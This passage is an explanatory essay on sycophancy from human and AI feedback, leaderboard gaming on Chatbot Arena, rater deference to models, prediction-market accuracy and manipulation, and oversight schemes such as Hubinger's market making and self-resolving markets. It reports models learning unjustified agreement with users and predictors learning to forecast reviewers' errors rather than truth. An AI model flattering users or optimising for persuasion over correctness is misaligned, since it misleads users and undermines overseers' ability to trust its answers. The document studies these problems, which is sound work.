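OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the thumbs-up signal from the other changes, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. Memory may also have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, and unjustified agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and only 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, so developers can evidently build models that such a profile barely affects.

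### Public rankings

Developers also use people's preferences to show that their models are better than competitors'. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site ranks the models by scores it calculates from the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

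*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some companies had an unfair advantage. Developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will tend to be too high, because luck helps decide which version comes top.

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because publishing the best of many scores exploits that noise.

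The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave gains of 50 to 100 points, but Arena objected that this relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The identical copies allow a rough independent estimate. Their margins of about 20 points imply a standard error of about 10, and the highest score among 27 equally good versions will on average be about two standard errors too high, or roughly 20 points. That is enough to pass several rivals in a crowded ranking, although it corresponds to winning only 53% of votes. As Arena says, fresh votes would remove this error.

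Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI model grades Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't prove that human voters would respond the same way. Neither side is neutral, and many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

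Arena said that any developer could test private versions, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had arrived. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response ignored the main problem, which was that choosing the best of dozens of private scores encourages companies to game the ranking. Earlier that April, Willison (2025) had quoted the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference.

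Arena argues that private tests help developers find their best models, but "best" here means most popular with voters. Collecting new votes can't correct for a preference that voters share. If they like agreeable answers, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to publish an agreeable one.

### Raters who defer to the model

Raters may also accept an answer simply because they trust the model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* suggests that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

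Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they score 82% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70). This is well above what either would score alone, and it doesn't require any ability to judge the model's arguments. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

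The original transcripts fit this explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so this pattern doesn't prove the explanation. The pattern didn't appear on questions about stories that people had no time to read in full, where they had little knowledge of their own.

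*Confirmation bias* also reports two new experiments with questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban that few participants could answer themselves. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. With its help, people were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. A second group, who first read an argument for each option, scored 73%. In an exploratory analysis, these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. However, the second group's stated confidence was less realistic than the first group's.

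In the main experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That group scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others and 75% for GPT-4.

Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested would have led a beginner towards the right answer. These were older models and simple forms of help, so the results provide little evidence about a debate with a capable opponent. But they show that giving raters more time and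 a search engine isn't enough to make their ratings track the truth.

### Adding ground truth to the ratings

If a computer can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, their models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Success depends on how thorough the check is. The reward that produced misleading programs was also automatic, but it used only two easy tests, while the full set averaged 34 per problem.

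Experts can supply ground truth where no automatic test exists. Sharma and colleagues estimated the upper limit of this approach using a hypothetical perfect rater who always prefers the truth. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and selected the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, and the perfect rater did so about 25% of the time, since even a perfect rater can't select a truthful answer if the model never writes one. Real experts would do worse than the perfect rater, and they often disagree on questions such as which research plan is better.

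AI critics are cheaper than experts, but the evidence that they help is mixed. The research questions GPT-4 wrote didn't help the freelancers, who had to work through legal and medical sources they barely understood. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped some AI judges, which could confirm the specific failures the critics named.

Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the preference for agreement either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small model on scores from an AI judge that used those instructions. Instructions that emphasised a value produced unjustified agreement in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured its opposite. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it; 20 random values had effects in both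 directions. The request to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions it wrote for "social harmony" still told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

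## Prediction markets on replications and on events

People who bet on a false claim in a prediction market lose money, while raters who choose a flattering wrong answer usually lose nothing.

### How a market rewards accuracy

Small markets often have too few people to trade with one another, so a sponsor may fund a program that always buys and sells. The economist Robin Hanson devised a pricing rule for such programs, called the logarithmic market scoring rule. To raise the price of a claim from *p*₀ to *p*₁, a trader has to buy

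$$\text{shares} = b \ln \frac{p_1(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_1)} \qquad \text{at a total cost of} \qquad b \ln \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

Here *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price, and each share pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose *b* is 100, the price is 0.50 and a trader believes the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Raising the price to 0.80 takes about 139 shares, which cost about 92. The trader expects to collect 0.80 × 139, or about 111, for a profit of about 19. The expected profit would be about 17 if the trader stopped at 0.70 and about 15 if they went on to 0.90. The trader therefore does best by moving the price to 0.80, the probability they assign to the claim.

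The trader earns this profit only because someone later settles the question. The trader gains 47 if the claim is true and loses 92 if it is false. A trader who misjudges the odds and buys at the same prices when the real chance is 50% loses 22 on average. If the organisers cancelled the market and refunded everyone, traders would earn nothing from good judgement. If nobody settled the question, the trader could profit only by selling the shares to people who had become more optimistic, with or without good reason.

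### Bets on which studies will replicate

Replications suit this method because each one ends with a published result. Dreber and colleagues (2015) set up markets on the Open Science Collaboration's psychology replications, and Camerer and colleagues (2018) did the same for their replications of studies from *Nature* and *Science*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of four such projects, all of which used Hanson's rule. Researchers read about each study and its replication plan, estimated in a survey how likely it was to replicate, and then traded for up to two weeks with tokens they could exchange for money. The table counts a final price or average survey answer of at least 50% as a prediction that the study would replicate.

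| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

True findings had a large advantage, if replication is the test of truth. The counts imply that traders expected success for about 94% of the findings that later replicated and 47% of those that didn't, a gap of 47 points. When traders were wrong, they were nearly always too optimistic. Only three of the 31 findings they expected to fail replicated.

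It is less clear that trading caused this accuracy. The markets' lead over the surveys in the last row could be due to chance. Prices were significantly closer to the outcomes on average, with an average error of 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the surveys. But when Gordon and colleagues treated each survey answer as a vote and used the share of votes as the forecast, the surveys' average error fell to 0.39. A later project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, found a correlation of 0.90 between survey answers and prices. The markets may have improved the survey answers, though, since people may think harder about a question when they know they will soon bet on it.

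A simple rule based on the original *p*-value would have done about as well as either method. Of the findings with a *p*-value of 0.005 or less, meaning strong statistical evidence, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been right 72–74% of the time.

Traders also bet on whether a finding will replicate, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. A trader who thinks a finding is true but the replication is too small to detect it should bet on failure. This weakens an argument that Gideon Nave, one of the project's leaders, made in the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Nave said the markets' success made it less plausible that faulty replications explained the failures. But the traders had seen the replication plans, so they could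 have foreseen a faulty replication as well as a false finding.

### Newer forecasts by people and machines

Recent results are similar or slightly worse. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), markets and surveys each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly (64%). Always predicting success would have been right 16 times. Market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes than survey answers did (0.43 compared with 0.26), but both figures are very uncertain because there were so few studies.

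As part of the SCORE programme, two teams forecast whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate, and researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications. According to *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, the team that used prediction markets was right 73% of the time and the team that used structured group discussion was right 68% of the time, a difference of about two studies. The two methods ranked findings equally well: given one finding that replicated and one that did not, each method scored the replicated one higher 76% of the time.

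In a 2025 project on COVID-19 research, the organisers set each market's starting price from the original *p*-value. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that these starting prices were right 76% of the time and the final prices 69% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so trading may not have made the prices less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped.

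If traders rely largely on *p*-values, they should do worse on ideas that nobody has tested. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (2021) reports markets and surveys in which 39 researchers forecast the results for 22 new hypotheses. Neither method predicted the results well. The sample is small, but an overseer choosing between untested research plans would also lack prior evidence.

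Automated forecasts of replication were poor at first but have improved. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that SCORE's machine systems, one of which used a market of bots, failed to separate findings that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% between the first two rounds. The Center reports that in the third round, only eight of 15 teams had a model that beat forecasting a 50% chance for every claim. Even so, 61% of the claims with the highest scores replicated, compared with 29% of those with the lowest.

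### Large public markets

Markets on public events involve far more money. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts $54.4 billion in bets on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange. Political questions made up 4% of its markets but drew $19.7 billion of the bets. The median market had only $5,817 in total trading.

Prediction market prices on the 2024 US presidential race were more accurate than forecasts based on polls. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had the best scores in every state it compared. But state results tend to move together, so a forecaster who leaned towards the eventual winner would look good in most states. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast and bet against Kalshi's prices on control of the House of Representatives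 would have earned 32 cents per dollar staked. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which were open for only six days and attracted little trading, were less accurate.

Prices are well calibrated if, for example, events priced at 62 cents happen 62% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts and found that calibration depended on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading. A price of 62 cents can therefore correspond to different probabilities in different markets. Good calibration also isn't enough for an overseer to separate true claims from false ones. If half of all claims are true, a price of 50 cents on every claim is perfectly calibrated but is the same for true and false claims.

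Trading volume can be misleading too. In wash trading, people buy from and sell to accounts they control or collude with. This needn't distort the price, but it makes a market look busier than it is, and it can make a few people's bets look like the judgement of a large crowd. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for accounts that repeatedly opened and closed positions, mainly with other accounts that did the same. They estimated that such trading made up nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 and peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, though nobody can prove which trades were fictitious. Polymarket charged no fees and didn't verify identities, and some users hoped that high volume would earn them free tokens. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds no information to a market.

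### Insiders and disputed rulings

Someone who knows the answer can make a price more accurate. With *b* at 100 and a starting price of 0.50, an insider who knows that a claim is true can push the price close to 1 and earn up to 69. On an exchange, that money comes from other traders, who may stop betting on questions where they expect to face insiders. In January 2026, a Polymarket account made about $400,000 from bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, some placed shortly before US forces captured him. The timing led to suspicions that the trader had inside information.

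Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. Many contracts depend on whether something happens by a certain date, so an official could make money by delaying an announcement for a day. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) tries to separate the part of a Polymarket price that reflects whether an event will happen at all from the part that reflects its timing.

Even when trading is honest, a prediction market's payouts depend on whoever settles it. In 2025, Polymarket referred disputes to a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA. Votes counted in proportion to the tokens staked. People who voted with the majority earned rewards, and the others lost a little of their stake. In March, the voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries didn't sign one until the end of April. One holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the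 votes. Polymarket said the ruling contradicted its own clarification of the question but gave no refunds, so traders who had correctly judged that there was no deal lost money.

Vague wording also causes disputes. In July 2025, the outcome of a market with more than $200 million in trading depended on whether the jacket and trousers Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn to a NATO summit counted as a suit.

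### How long a manipulated price lasts

Some people trade to change what observers believe rather than to make money. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) that such traders can improve a market by subsidising informed ones. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and a manipulator pushes its price from 0.50 to 0.80. Under Hanson's rule, the manipulator loses 22 on average, and an informed trader who pushes the price back to 0.50 expects to gain the same 22. The prospect of this profit gives people a reason to research the claim.

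In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how well prices recover from manipulation in 817 markets on the site Manifold, where traders at the time bet with a currency they could convert into charitable donations. They raised the price by five percentage points in some randomly chosen markets, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone. This created a ten-point gap between the first two groups.

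| Time after the trades | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders had therefore undone less than half of the manipulation after two months. Prices recovered faster in busier markets. In the first week, the gap shrank by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and by 17% in the others. It shrank by 47% where Metaculus, another forecasting site, had forecast the same question, and by 23% elsewhere, though this difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi also moved prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency convertible to dollars. The gap again narrowed but was still visible six days later.

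These markets were easy to manipulate, because the main experiment excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Earlier evidence from a much busier market was more reassuring. Camerer (1998) placed large random bets on racehorses and then cancelled them, and the effect on the odds seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes.

The scoring rule helps explain why small manipulations last. A trader who corrects a price from 0.80 to its proper value of 0.50 can expect to earn 22 on a stake of 47. Correcting a price from 0.55 to 0.50 brings an expected profit of only 0.50 on a stake of about 10, and the trader may have to wait months for it. Manifold uses a different pricing formula, but its reward also shrinks much faster than the error.

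Traders may also treat the manipulated price as information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader with an initial belief π who sees a price *p* adopts the belief

$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi$$

where λ is how much weight the trader gives the price. If λ is 0.5, a trader who thought a claim had a 50% chance moves to 52.5% on seeing a price of 55 cents. If λ is 1, everyone accepts the new price and nobody corrects it.

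When some traders have inside knowledge, it makes sense to hesitate before betting against a sudden large bet, because it may come from one of them. In October 2024, about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump raised his price on Polymarket, and many observers suspected manipulation. The trader later said that private polls had prompted the bets. Others would have lost if they had automatically bet against the suspected manipulator.

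The subsidy argument is partly right. Other traders push prices back, and Sirolly and colleagues found that groups of wash-trading accounts typically lost money, partly to outsiders who intercepted their trades. But informed people correct a price only if they notice the error and expect enough profit from fixing it. Settlement eventually removes the manipulation, since the final price goes to 0 or 1 whatever happened before, but that is too late for someone who has already acted on the manipulated price.

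### Market making for AI

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training models with a simulated market. The idea began with a trader who can change the event being bet on, such as an official who can delay an announcement. This trader profits most by moving the event's probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price stays the same, presumably no available action would change the probability much. In Hubinger's proposal, the event is what a person will finally think about a question, and the trader's actions are arguments.

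Training uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to run:

1. The predictor estimates that a human reviewer will end up 70% confident that the program is safe.
2. The adversary looks for the argument that will move the reviewer furthest from this estimate. It points out a bug, and the reviewer's confidence falls to 20%.
3. The predictor revises its estimate to 20%. The adversary now shows that the faulty code never runs, and confidence rises to 65%.
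4. The process continues until no argument moves the reviewer away from the predictor's estimate.
5. Developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which has learned to answer "about 65%" at the start.

The adversary's reward must depend on one step at a time. If it earned points for all the movement it caused, it could first use a misleading argument to raise confidence from 70% to 90% and then reveal the bug, earning 90 points instead of 50. Hubinger would also let the adversary question earlier versions of itself to expose their lies, and use the predictor to help check both models for signs of longer-term planning.

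Market making could in principle bring out every persuasive argument, unlike a debate between two assigned answers. But one reader objected that it asks more of the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who can add only two numbers at a time has to check the sum of 1,024 numbers. A debate could settle this in about ten steps by repeatedly halving the list, as in the prime-counting example. In market making, the reviewer might need to see more than 1,000 additions. Hubinger replied that the reviewer could rely on the predictor's own totals for each half, but the reviewer would then be trusting totals they couldn't check.

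The larger problem is that the predictor forecasts the reviewer's opinion, not whether the program is safe. If the reviewer finds a false argument more convincing than its refutation, the predictor is rewarded for forecasting that mistake. Hubinger acknowledges this risk, which also applies to debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and presents it as a way to elicit their honest beliefs through incentives instead of persuasion. But honest beliefs can be wrong, and the incentives don't depend on any ground truth that could correct them.

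### Questions that nobody ever settles

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty without ground truth by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this idea to build a market that settles itself. After each forecast, the market closes with some probability, and nearly everyone's pay then depends on the last forecast. If that forecast is *r*, someone who forecast *q* gets the score

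$$S = r \ln q + (1-r) \ln(1-q)$$

A forecaster's best strategy is to report what they expect *r* to be. This encourages honest forecasts if the last forecaster is honest and knows everything the earlier ones knew and more. For example, if the last forecaster will know for certain whether a claim is true, an earlier forecaster who gives it a 20% chance of being true expects *r* to be 1 with a 20% chance and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.20, so the earlier forecaster's best report is their honest estimate.

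The method can fail if people expect the last forecaster to be mistaken:

1. An expert has good evidence that a popular claim has only a 20% chance of being true.
2. The expert can't easily demonstrate this, and expects later forecasters to follow popular opinion and say 70%.
3. Reporting 70% therefore earns the expert a better score than reporting 20%, as the table shows.
4. The next forecaster sees another report of 70%, which strengthens the expectation that the final forecast will be 70%.
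5. The market closes at 70%. Everyone who followed popular opinion scores well, and the expert's evidence never affects the price.

| Expert's report | Average score if the truth settles the question | Score if a final forecast of 70% settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.50 | −1.19 |
| 70% | −1.03 | −0.61 |

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a financial bubble, in which prices have no underlying value to return to. The comparison is too harsh if later forecasters are better informed, but an overseer would need a way to know whether they are. The UMA votes have the same weakness, since voters earn rewards for agreeing with the majority.

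One replication market ended up paying traders according to its own prices because the replications took much longer than planned. It predicted 75% of the results correctly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that this doesn't show that self-settling markets work, because the traders had expected the replication results to determine their pay.

An overseer who can check only some answers could settle a random tenth of the questions and refund all bets on the rest. The trader in the first example would still do best by moving the price to 0.80. Their expected profit would fall from 19 to 1.9, but the sponsor could restore it by making *b* ten times as large. If the overseer instead settled the other nine-tenths by the final forecast, the expert who believes 20% and expects a final forecast of 70% would do best by reporting 65% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 70%), so the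 real checks would barely affect the answer.
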